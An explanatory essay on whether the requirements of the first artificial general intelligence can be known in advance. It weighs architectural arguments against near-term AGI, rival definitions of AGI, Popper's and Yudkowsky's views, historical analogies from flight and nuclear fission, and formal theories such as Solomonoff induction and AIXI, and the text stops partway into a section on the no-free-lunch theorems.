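# Can the requirements of the first general AI be known in advance? The dispute over architectural arguments against near-term AI

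## What is the dispute about, and what would count as a requirement?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do or learn roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. Researchers disagree about how far off it is, and part of their disagreement is about design. Nearly all of the strongest AI systems of 2026 are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and act. Several prominent researchers think this kind of system lacks something general intelligence requires and that making it larger will not help. The best known of them is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta and now works on a different design at his start-up, AMI Labs. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according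 to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His critics reply that no one can list the requirements of such a machine before one has been built.

### An argument with three premises

An architectural argument against near-term AGI has this form:

1. AGI requires X.
2. Present systems cannot have X.
3. Building a system that has X will take a long time.

Some authors argue that AGI is not near because it requires something current systems lack. They differ on what that is. One list, in *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, includes video prediction, learning from few examples and planning at several levels of detail.

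The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an unusually explicit example in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten and was bothered that they did not improve. A human editor notices small mistakes and improves over months, whereas a model loses what it picked up about his preferences when the session ends. The requirement he proposes is continual learning, meaning lasting learning from new experience after the main training has ended. He thinks AI cannot replace most office workers without it, saw "no obvious way to slot in" such learning to present models, and gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032.

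Each premise can be false while the other two are true. Continual learning might be unnecessary if companies can train a model beforehand in enough skills for enough jobs. Patel considers that hopeless. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves or AGI "is not imminent", because people do not need to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. But a company with a large enough budget might still be able to train a model through such rehearsal, even though people do not need it.

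Alternatively, continual learning might be necessary but achievable with present designs. In June 2025, one observer saw "no obvious way" to do this, which is a much weaker claim than saying it cannot be done.

Or X might be necessary and missing, but somebody might supply it quickly. Patel noted that seven years before he wrote, the first GPT model had only just come out. In a later essay, he expected laboratories to release something they would call continual learning within a year, and the human-level version to take perhaps another 5 to 10 years. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that the remaining problems are "tractable" but still difficult. In effect, he doubted that present methods are a dead end but still expected a long wait. How long counts as "not soon" is also partly a matter of taste. Patel, for example, called his own forecast pretty wild.

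Since the argument needs every premise, it supports its conclusion less strongly than the evidence supports any single premise. Write R for "AGI requires X", C for "present systems cannot have X" and L for "getting X will take long". Then

P(R and C and L) = P(R) × P(C given R) × P(L given R and C).

Someone who gives each of the three factors 80% should give the conjunction about 51%. The other 49% is the probability that the conjunction is false, not the probability that AGI is near. AGI could be distant for reasons unrelated to X, such as a shortage of chips or an obstacle that nobody has noticed, so refuting an architectural argument removes only one reason for expecting a long wait.

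### Necessary, sufficient, or needed on one route

"Requires" is ambiguous here. A property is necessary if no generally intelligent system could lack it. A set of properties is sufficient if every system that had all of them would be generally intelligent. One route to AGI can also need something that another route does not.

Early aviation illustrates the difference between what is necessary for a goal, what is sufficient for it, and what only a particular approach needs. Any heavier-than-air machine needs a source of lift to hold up its weight. The complete design of the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer was sufficient for a short powered flight. The Wrights' approach needed wing-warping, in which cables twisted the wings to keep the Flyer level, but later builders did the same job with hinged flaps. Feathers and flapping muscles, together with the rest of a bird, are also sufficient for flight.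 An engineer who concluded from this that a flying machine needs feathers would have mistaken part of a sufficient set for a necessary property. There is the same risk in arguing from human abilities. People learn continually and are generally intelligent, but this does not show that a machine must learn continually to be generally intelligent.

The dispute concerns the *first* AGI, and a first version only has to work. The Flyer had no wheels, was hard to hold steady, and flew for 59 seconds at most. A property is therefore not a requirement just because it would make a design cheap, compact or elegant. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Musser quotes Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher who thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet. This is plausible as a description of good design, but it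 needs a further argument to count as a requirement for the first AGI.

Self-driving cars work even though they learn far less efficiently than people. A learner driver in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The article argues that LLMs may likewise reach AGI despite learning inefficiently, before any more elegant design is ready.

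Cost limits this reply. Even if general AI could in principle be built without a given property, that property may still be a requirement in practice if every design without it costs more than anyone can pay. Patel notes that the computation used to train leading systems has grown more than fourfold a year, and argues that supplies of chips and power cannot sustain that growth beyond this decade.

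### The list changes with the definition

What AGI requires also depends on what "AGI" means, and the definitions in use fall mostly into three families.

One definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, that the definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most".

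Other accounts of general AI emphasize breadth across human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, makes each worth ten points, and calls a system AGI only if it scores 100. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) also lists ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, and proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

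The remaining family measures learning itself. According to *PotARCin* (2026), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. The latest ARC test, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces, puts a system in an unfamiliar environment and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take.

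Whether general AI requires lasting memory, the ability to store something today and use it next month, depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, 57 points overall and none out of ten for storing new long-term memories. A system with that gap can never pass 90 on their scale, so memory is a requirement by definition. OpenAI's definition does not mention memory, so whether an AI needs it is an empirical question about how much valuable work it can do without it. Patel guessed in 2025 that if progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. *PotARCin* specifies that the learning in Chollet's definition happens within a single task, as the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and excludes continual learning. Under that definition, a system could do very well even if it forgot each new puzzle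 after quickly working it out. It would do badly if it needed millions of examples to learn each office job, even if it could eventually do them all.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, concludes from comparisons of this kind that the definitions measure different quantities. One example is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passes if the standard is task performance, fails on breadth and on learning efficiency, and is undecided on the economic standard because there is too little data about replaced labour. One person did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence in late 2026. But more evidence about the systems would not by itself resolve the differences between the standards. Some people hold that AGI arrived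 with the first LLMs, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser.

Even when a definition of AGI includes memory, it requires an ability rather than the kind of mechanism that architectural arguments are about. Burnell and colleagues assess what a system can accomplish, regardless of how, and think it likely that some aspects of human cognition do not matter for machines at all. Under their approach, a system that kept good notes and searched them well might pass a memory test. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter because they want to find out whether a system has the underlying ability or uses a workaround to compensate for its absence. Under either approach, to get from "AGI must remember" to "LLMs cannot become AGI", someone has to show that no mechanism in or around an LLM could remember well enough.

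### How a present system works

The network is nearly always a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a network can have hundreds of billions of them.

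Pretraining sets the weights. The network works through an enormous body of text, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly nudges the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. This quantity is zero when the network gives the true next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Pretraining alone produces a text predictor. Given a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with five more questions, as a printed exam would.

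Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights according to rewards. At first the rewards came mostly from people who rated answers, but increasingly they come from programs that check solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The news site Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining. After training, developers usually freeze the weights.

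In use, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Many models write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, and read it back before they answer. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts is called a harness. If the model writes a request to run a program or search the web, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

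Suppose someone asks for the product of two twenty-digit numbers. A bare predictor must produce the leading digit of the answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and it will usually get the product wrong. With a chain of thought, a model can do long multiplication line by line. With a tool that runs code, it can write a one-line program and copy out the answer. So the claim that LLMs cannot multiply large numbers may be true of the bare predictor but not of a system that includes a chain of thought or a code tool.

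The same has happened to less trivial claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people used to say LLMs think only in a single pass and cannot perform long chains of reasoning. Models now write such chains, then review and extend them. Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear whether LLMs can reach superintelligence, and that other approaches may get there soon even if LLMs don't. LeCun claimed in a recent interview, which Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November, that training on written data alone can never produce human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle whether systems that also train on images, sound and the results of their own actions can reach it.

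However, pointing to the whole system wins the argument only if the workaround works. Patel had already considered a harness that condenses a long session into a summary every half hour, and found that the model would then undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He compares the method to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written notes. Burnell and colleagues also see a measurement problem, because a test of a system's memory becomes a test of its searching if it looks up historical events on the internet. They still recommend evaluating the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose the components and the components may not be separable. That seems the right choice for a question about when AGI will arrive, because people build and use whole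 systems. An architectural argument then has to explain why the additions will not make up for what the model lacks, as Patel attempts to do with the saxophone comparison.

### Three positions

The disputants fall roughly into three camps on whether anyone can know the requirements beforehand. Some think the requirements are unknowable until a working system exists. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT 5* expresses a milder form of that doubt, saying of current AI, "I dunno what's missing, but something is". Others think the requirements are known and unmet. LeCun, who called LLMs a dead end in the talk that Dina (2026) covered in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, says the missing piece is a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change. Patel says it is continual learning, and Yuan Cao of the start-up Unreasonable Labs says it is structured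 concepts that a system can revise for itself. They could all be right, since AGI might need all of these things, but their disagreement over which gap matters most lends some support to those who doubt that anyone knows. The third camp holds that theory already constrains the answer, and appeals to mathematical definitions of intelligence, to proofs about what machines can compute, or to the human brain as the one working example.

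None of these positions implies a date for the first general AI. Sarma and colleagues treat whether scaling (adding computation and data to present designs) will be enough as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Rejecting the sceptics' lists doesn't commit a person to answering yes, because someone who thinks the requirements are unknowable is no more justified in saying that scaling will be enough than in saying that it won't.

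## Can anyone know what general AI requires before it exists?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. If he was right, and if AGI depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, any list of its requirements is partly a guess at what those discoveries will be.

Popper was attacking Marx and others who claimed to have found laws of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five-step argument in the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Its premises are that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods. Popper concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, that there can be no theoretical history on the model of theoretical physics, and that the search for laws of history is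 misguided. McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the trends of his day and could not have known what farmers would later learn about producing food.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper's reason for it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", a line quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

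Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the idea in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. By the time the first has described a rim, spokes and a hub, the wheel has been invented, and there is nothing left to predict. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can rationally predict an invention that consists in working out a radically new concept. He stresses "radically" because Jules Verne could write about flying machines by combining the concepts of a bird and a machine, which his readers already had.

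MacIntyre also argues from logic. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every formula in a sufficiently rich branch of mathematics, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no program could pick out even some of the theorems that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. That doesn't follow, because Church's result only rules out a procedure that works for every formula. Procedures exist for restricted classes, including one, known since 1929, that decides every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication.

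### What the argument leaves open

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, nobody has it now. But the definition doesn't show how much such knowledge there will be, or that nobody can foresee its general shape. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some questions wrong because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The future probably does hold surprises, but the reason to expect them is that there were surprises in the past, not that the definition implies them.

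A second difficulty in applying the argument to AI is that MacIntyre's version covers only radically new concepts. If AGI turns out to be a combination of existing ideas, with more computation and better training, then the argument doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to Verne's flying machine. To use the argument against every list of requirements, someone would first have to show that AGI needs a radically new concept, which is itself a claim about what AGI requires.

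Even where a new concept is needed, people can often say something about it beforehand. The Stone Age forecaster could have pointed out, without inventing anything, that a better way of moving heavy stones would have to reduce the effort of dragging them. A wheel meets that condition, and so do a sledge on ice and a raft. Popper's argument rules out knowing the full design of a future invention, but it leaves room for knowing a bound or condition that every design must meet. Popper himself allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

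### Yudkowsky's argument from history

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim that is harder to dismiss. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues against waiting for an unmistakable sign that AGI is close before starting work on its safety. Part of his case is that nobody can know AGI is far away. That would require knowing which pieces are missing and how hard each is to get, and he thinks such insight is "unlikely to be available until the puzzle is complete". This is a claim about how technology usually develops, so historical evidence can support or undermine it.

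Yudkowsky's own historical examples are two bad forecasts. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first reactor. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so an expert's pessimism is weak evidence. He does not conclude that a technology is near whenever experts call it distant, since people had also said flight was fifty years away when it really was decades away. Suppose experts call a technology distant 90% of the time when it is distant and 80% of the time when it is near. Someone who starts at even odds and then hears an expert call it distant should become only about 53% confident that it is distant.

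He also thinks that experts judge by the tools they have. In 2017 he asked how many years back one would have to go for a graduate student in 2017 to be able to match, with a week of work, everything the whole field could do with neural networks at that earlier time. The most common answer was five years. So researchers who find today's problems exhausting are right about today's tools, but those tools may be obsolete before the date they are forecasting.

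Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other concerned Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to, such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The best programs scored 50 to 60%, and the panellist said that none would reach 80 or 90% in two years. Yudkowsky thought a new result of about 70% should make the panellist nervous, but the forecast seems to have held, since programs came close to 90% only in 2019. Experts can sometimes correctly predict what AI will not do soon, at least on a well-defined test and over a short period. The panel's silence is still a good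 reason to distrust confident statements about what will be impossible in ten years.

Yudkowsky's survey evidence is less clear. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but a second group, asked about every *occupation*, gave the same chance within 121 years. The question's framing changed the answer by decades. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that people were giving numbers for something they could not estimate. A reader replied beneath the essay that the second group had first estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, and may have wanted "all occupations" to come later than those.

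Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same caution to LLMs. On the page about LLMs that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it is unclear whether LLMs can reach superintelligence. They discuss LLMs because this approach currently works, and they say that studying it also shows "just how little anyone knows about these new minds humanity is growing". They do make one generalization, that the field is good at overcoming obstacles and at inventing new architectures when it needs them. This generalization is based on the field's record and doesn't depend on knowing what general AI requires, but it gives no date for general AI's arrival.

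### The chain reaction and the aeroplane

Both of Yudkowsky's examples look different once one asks what Fermi and Wright already knew about requirements.

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and described it in a patent application the next year. Each nuclear reaction would have to release neutrons that set off, on average, at least one more. Nobody had discovered nuclear fission yet, and the first elements he suggested were the wrong ones. The condition was right all the same, because it comes from counting. In modern terms, let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A thousand fissions lead to

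1,000 × kⁿ

fissions n generations later. If k is 0.9, about five are left after fifty generations. If k is 1.1, there are more than 117,000. A self-sustaining reactor needs k to be at least one, whatever it is made of.

Fermi knew the requirement when he made his pessimistic forecast in 1939, but he doubted that uranium could meet it. Measurements settled the question. In 1941 his group built a test pile that was too small to sustain a reaction and calculated that k would be 0.87 even in a very large pile of the same materials. With purer materials and a better arrangement, they got a value above one by the summer of 1942, and the reactor ran that December. For about the last year before it ran, anyone with access to the results could see how far the group was from meeting the requirement.

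People also listed the requirements for powered flight before achieving it. In 1799, a century before the Wrights, the English baronet George Cayley separated the problem of lift from the problem of thrust. His design had fixed wings for lift, a separate means of propulsion, and a tail for stability and steering. In September 1901, Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that the difficulties fell into three groups: wings, power, and balance and steering. He already had a list of requirements when he made his fifty-year forecast only weeks earlier.

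But the list was much less useful than Szilard's condition. Lift had to equal weight, but the formula engineers used to calculate lift included a constant from the eighteenth century that was about 50% too large. The Wrights discovered this in 1901 after their gliders lifted less than the formula predicted. The requirement for control was even vaguer, because it didn't specify how much control a machine needed or how to tell when it had enough. Cayley's tail didn't let a pilot correct a roll to one side, and some designers thought a naturally stable machine would hardly need correcting.

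These cases support Yudkowsky on dates more than on requirements. Both men knew what their inventions had to do but were badly wrong about how long the work would take. The cases therefore count against the claim that nobody can know a requirement before the thing exists. They also show that a correct requirement does not establish the third premise of an architectural argument, that meeting the requirement will take a long time.

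The requirements of AGI could be known in advance, as those of the chain reaction were, if researchers had three things that Szilard's condition gave nuclear engineers: a fixed statement of the goal, a condition that theory shows every possible design must meet, and a way to measure how far an unfinished system falls short. The rival definitions of AGI show that even the goal is in dispute. Theory does supply some conditions. For example, a machine that must remember a million independent yes-or-no facts needs at least a million bits of storage, because with fewer it could not have a different state for each possible combination of answers. But a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, and a requirement helps with forecasting only if present systems fail to meet it. Nobody has a measure for AGI like the one for the chain reaction, which had reached 0.87 and needed to reach one.

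Most proposed lists of AGI's requirements are more like Wilbur Wright's. "Memory", "planning" and "a world model" name jobs a system must do, as "control" did. They may well be the right jobs, but the lists usually omit how much of each is required and a test that would show when a system has it.

### Deutsch's missing theory

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, thinks general AI requires a theory that nobody has yet. In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 *Aeon* essay, he argues that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says that this claim about simulation was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. He nevertheless rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, since in his view the field had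 made no progress in six decades. io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarizes his remedy as a major breakthrough in understanding how human thought works, with help from philosophers.

Deutsch holds that the ability that sets human brains apart "cannot be specified" the way a program's other functions can. A programmer who wants payroll software can write down the correct output for each input. Nobody can do that for a program meant to discover new explanations, because the list of correct outputs would contain the discoveries. The forecaster in MacIntyre's wheel example faces the same problem. The introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) explains that he also follows Popper's account of science, in which people make bold guesses and then test them, rather than deriving theories from evidence. On this view, philosophy has to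 explain how people come up with good guesses.

Deutsch can say this consistently as a follower of Popper, because he names the subject of the missing theory without claiming to know its content. But his argument has a gap, because nobody needs to specify an output in advance if they can recognize a good one. A program that checks mathematical proofs does not contain the proofs it will accept, and developers can train a model by rewarding whatever passes. Deutsch could reply that no such checker exists for explanations in general. That is a better objection, but it turns his requirement into one about what people can check.

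Engineers also don't always need the theory first. The Wrights chose their wings from measurements in a home-made wind tunnel, before physicists had a satisfactory theory of why wings lift. LLM developers work similarly. Deutsch's requirement is therefore plausible for someone who wants to write an AGI line by line, but much less plausible for someone who trains one and finds out afterwards what it can do. Even Deutsch did not think the wait had to be long. At the end of his 2012 essay, he allows that only one idea might be missing, though it would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had.

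### Bakshi's list of 23

A much longer list appeared in July 2026. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, proposes 23 "structural constraints" on any general intelligence. Subhomoy Bakshi works at a law firm in New Delhi, and he draws on law, economics and anthropology as well as AI research. He examines six constraints in depth:

- symbol grounding, meaning that a system's symbols connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols
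- causal reasoning
- embodiment
- cultural transmission, or taking part in the handing down of knowledge
- institutional intelligence, or taking part in rule-governed organizations
- incentive compatibility, which includes reasoning about other agents' private information and conflicting interests

The other 17, which he calls candidates, include curiosity, emotion and a model of oneself. He argues that no constraint reduces to another, so progress on one does not bring progress on the rest, and scaling alone cannot produce AGI. He does not predict when AGI will arrive.

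Bakshi recognizes the main danger, which is mistaking incidental human traits for requirements of general intelligence. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, and it comes with every other property people have, including warm blood. To guard against this mistake, Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. He then applies a necessity test, keeping a constraint only if a system without it would fall short of that definition across some non-trivial class of domains.

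The test is hard to apply because nobody can examine a general intelligence that lacks the property, but in some cases theory can supply the answer instead. For causal reasoning, Bakshi relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that we cannot infer the effect of an intervention from correlations without further assumptions. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, for example, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Any agent that chooses actions well in unfamiliar situations needs some way to tell correlation from causation, whatever the agent is made of. This is a good argument for a requirement on what the agent knows, but it leaves open whether the agent gets that knowledge from its own experiments, from built-in assumptions or from reading about other people's experiments.

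Observations of people who lack a property can also help show whether general intelligence requires it. Some people who have been blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, so sight is not necessary. This kind of evidence is better for showing that a property is unnecessary than for showing that it is necessary. Bakshi cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could reason logically but had lost access to certain bodily signals and made poor decisions. These cases suggest that human brains use such signals to make decisions, but a machine might use another method.

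Bakshi has neither kind of support for much of the list, and he largely admits it. He says that the claim that a disembodied system cannot be generally intelligent "goes beyond the available evidence". He also leaves open whether curiosity, continuity of identity and learning in accumulating layers are necessary. Yet all of these remain among the 23, although the test was supposed to keep only what is necessary. He concedes that the method is "easier to state than to discharge". The legal and institutional items also place no obvious limit on how an agent could be built. They follow from his definition of generality, which counts law and business among the domains, because an agent that could not follow rules or understand contracts would fail in both.

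Bakshi also offers five predictions that evidence could refute:

1. Progress on symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning.
2. Scores for cultural transmission and institutional intelligence will rise and fall together more closely than either does with causal reasoning.
3. No single architectural advance will bring proportional gains in embodied and non-embodied tasks within one generation of models.
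4. Systems trained with incentive-compatible objectives will coordinate better than similar systems trained without them.
5. No single innovation will bring gains on several constraints at once.

He deserves credit for attaching thresholds to his predictions. The first fails, for example, if grounding and causal scores have a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of models within a year. But that threshold is a poor test of whether progress on one carries over to the other, since a company with more money and computation may do better on both for separate reasons. More importantly, none of the five predictions tests whether general intelligence needs the constraints. Four concern whether the constraints are independent of one another, but emotion, for instance, could be independent of causal reasoning and still be unnecessary for general intelligence. The fifth concerns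 whether a kind of training helps.

His main example is that reasoning models did very well on the first ARC puzzle test but then scored poorly on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, where the best result in the 2025 competition was about 24%. Later frontier models have scored well above that, so the low scores were real evidence of a gap but not evidence that the gap would last.

### If nobody knows, "soon" is a guess too

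Doubts about lists of what AGI requires are not evidence that AGI will arrive soon. Anyone confident that it is near must believe that it requires nothing that is both missing and slow to obtain, including anything nobody has thought of yet. If the requirements cannot be known in advance, neither that person nor a confident sceptic can know whether this belief is true.

Building an AGI would settle the dispute in favour of "soon" by showing that its ingredients were sufficient, but no number of failures could show in the same way that a missing ingredient was necessary. Until somebody builds one, the case for "soon" rests mostly on how fast abilities have been improving. Extrapolating that trend doesn't require a list of what AGI needs, but it does assume that no unmet requirement will interrupt it. Yudkowsky accepts this uncertainty, and suggests that the best forecasters may have said "Could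 be tomorrow, could be decades" both decades before a great invention and the day before it.

Saying that no one knows what AGI requires doesn't establish how likely it is to arrive soon. If someone knows only that AGI will arrive within a hundred years and treats every year as equally likely, they should give 5% to the next five years. If they instead rule out the first year and treat each doubling of the wait as equally likely, so that a wait of two to four years is as probable as one of twenty to forty, the figure is about 35%. Both people can say they have no idea what AGI requires, even though the first would consider its arrival within five years a long shot and the second would plan for it.

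## Does a mathematical theory of intelligence say what is required?

Mathematicians can define an ideal general intelligence exactly. It predicts almost as well as the best possible program for whatever it observes and uses those predictions to choose its actions, but no computer can run it. People who think theory already narrows down what AGI requires often start from this ideal, but they still have to show that it implies something about machines people could build.

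### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a method for predicting a sequence without knowing what kind of process generates it. The method has four steps:

1. List every program that could be generating the sequence, including programs that give probabilities instead of definite answers.
2. Give each program a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
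3. After each new symbol, multiply every program's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol.
4. Predict the next symbol by a weighted vote.

Suppose there are only three programs, with lengths invented for the example, and the data are 1010.

| Program | Length | Weight before | Share before | Probability of 1010 | Weight after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin for each bit | 3 bits | 32/256 | 78% | 1/16 | 2/256 | 18% |
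| Repeat 10 forever | 5 bits | 8/256 | 20% | 1 | 8/256 | 73% |
| Repeat 10100 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 2% | 1 | 1/256 | 9% |

The coin program starts with most of the weight because it is the shortest, but it gave the data a probability of only 1/16. The other two programs fit the data perfectly, so their weights relative to each other depend only on their lengths. The chance that the next bit is 1 is about 82%, which is the second program's 73% plus half of the coin program's 18%. If the next bit is 0, the second program is ruled out and the other two have 50% of the weight each.

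The real method uses every possible program. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, give a two-line proof that it works. Let q(x) be the probability that program q gives to the data x. Solomonoff's predictor gives the data the probability

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x),

summed over all programs q. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

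−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

Suppose prediction error is measured as in LLM training, but in bits. Then the total error of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of the best program by at most the program's length, however long the sequence is. If a 10,000-bit program describes the process, the extra error is at most 10,000 bits, even after a trillion symbols.

Nobody can calculate S exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever without producing one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

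### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

Around 2000 Marcus Hutter added decisions to Solomonoff's predictions and called the result AIXI. AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. It treats every program as a possible description of its surroundings and discards those that contradict anything it has seen. It then follows the policy π that maximizes

Σ 2^−ℓ(q) V(q, π),

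where the sum runs over the surviving programs q. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible future history, and V(q, π) is the total reward π would collect if q were the true environment. AIXI will therefore spend time exploring if what it learns is likely to pay off later.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a measure of intelligence. Shane Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and made it exact:

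Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
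- V(μ, π) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.

AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter also compare some much simpler agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. An agent that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards scores higher. Its score rises if the table covers the last two steps, and rises further if the agent also looks two steps ahead. One test environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing at first and a much larger reward on the way down, so an agent that considers only its next reward will climb only by accident.

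Memory and planning therefore raise the score, and this follows from the definition without appeal to the human brain. But the definition sets no score at which general intelligence begins. Legg and Hutter did not know what a person would score, though they suggested it might not be very high, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses. Without that figure, the measure can't show that a machine has reached the human range.

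The weights also fit human work badly. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, such as a simulated law practice, can add no more than 2^−1000 to the total, so an agent could fail at it completely and lose almost nothing. No one can calculate the score either, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical substitute and acknowledged that building a test from the definition "is not straightforward".

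Under the theory, an agent close to the ideal must behave as if it kept many explanations open, preferred the simpler ones that fit, and weighed the long-term results of its actions. Legg and Hutter's definition puts no limits on how the agent works inside or on the resources it uses. They left out resources deliberately, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

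For the first AGI, though, the amount of computation matters a great deal. Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a chosen length l and running time t. It needs roughly t × 2^l steps for each action. With l at 1,000 bits (125 bytes), that is more than 10^300 steps. The disagreement about LLMs is over which computationally feasible designs come close enough to the ideal, and the theory is of very little help in settling it.

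### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to rule out general learning. They show that all learning algorithms have the same average performance on unseen data across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

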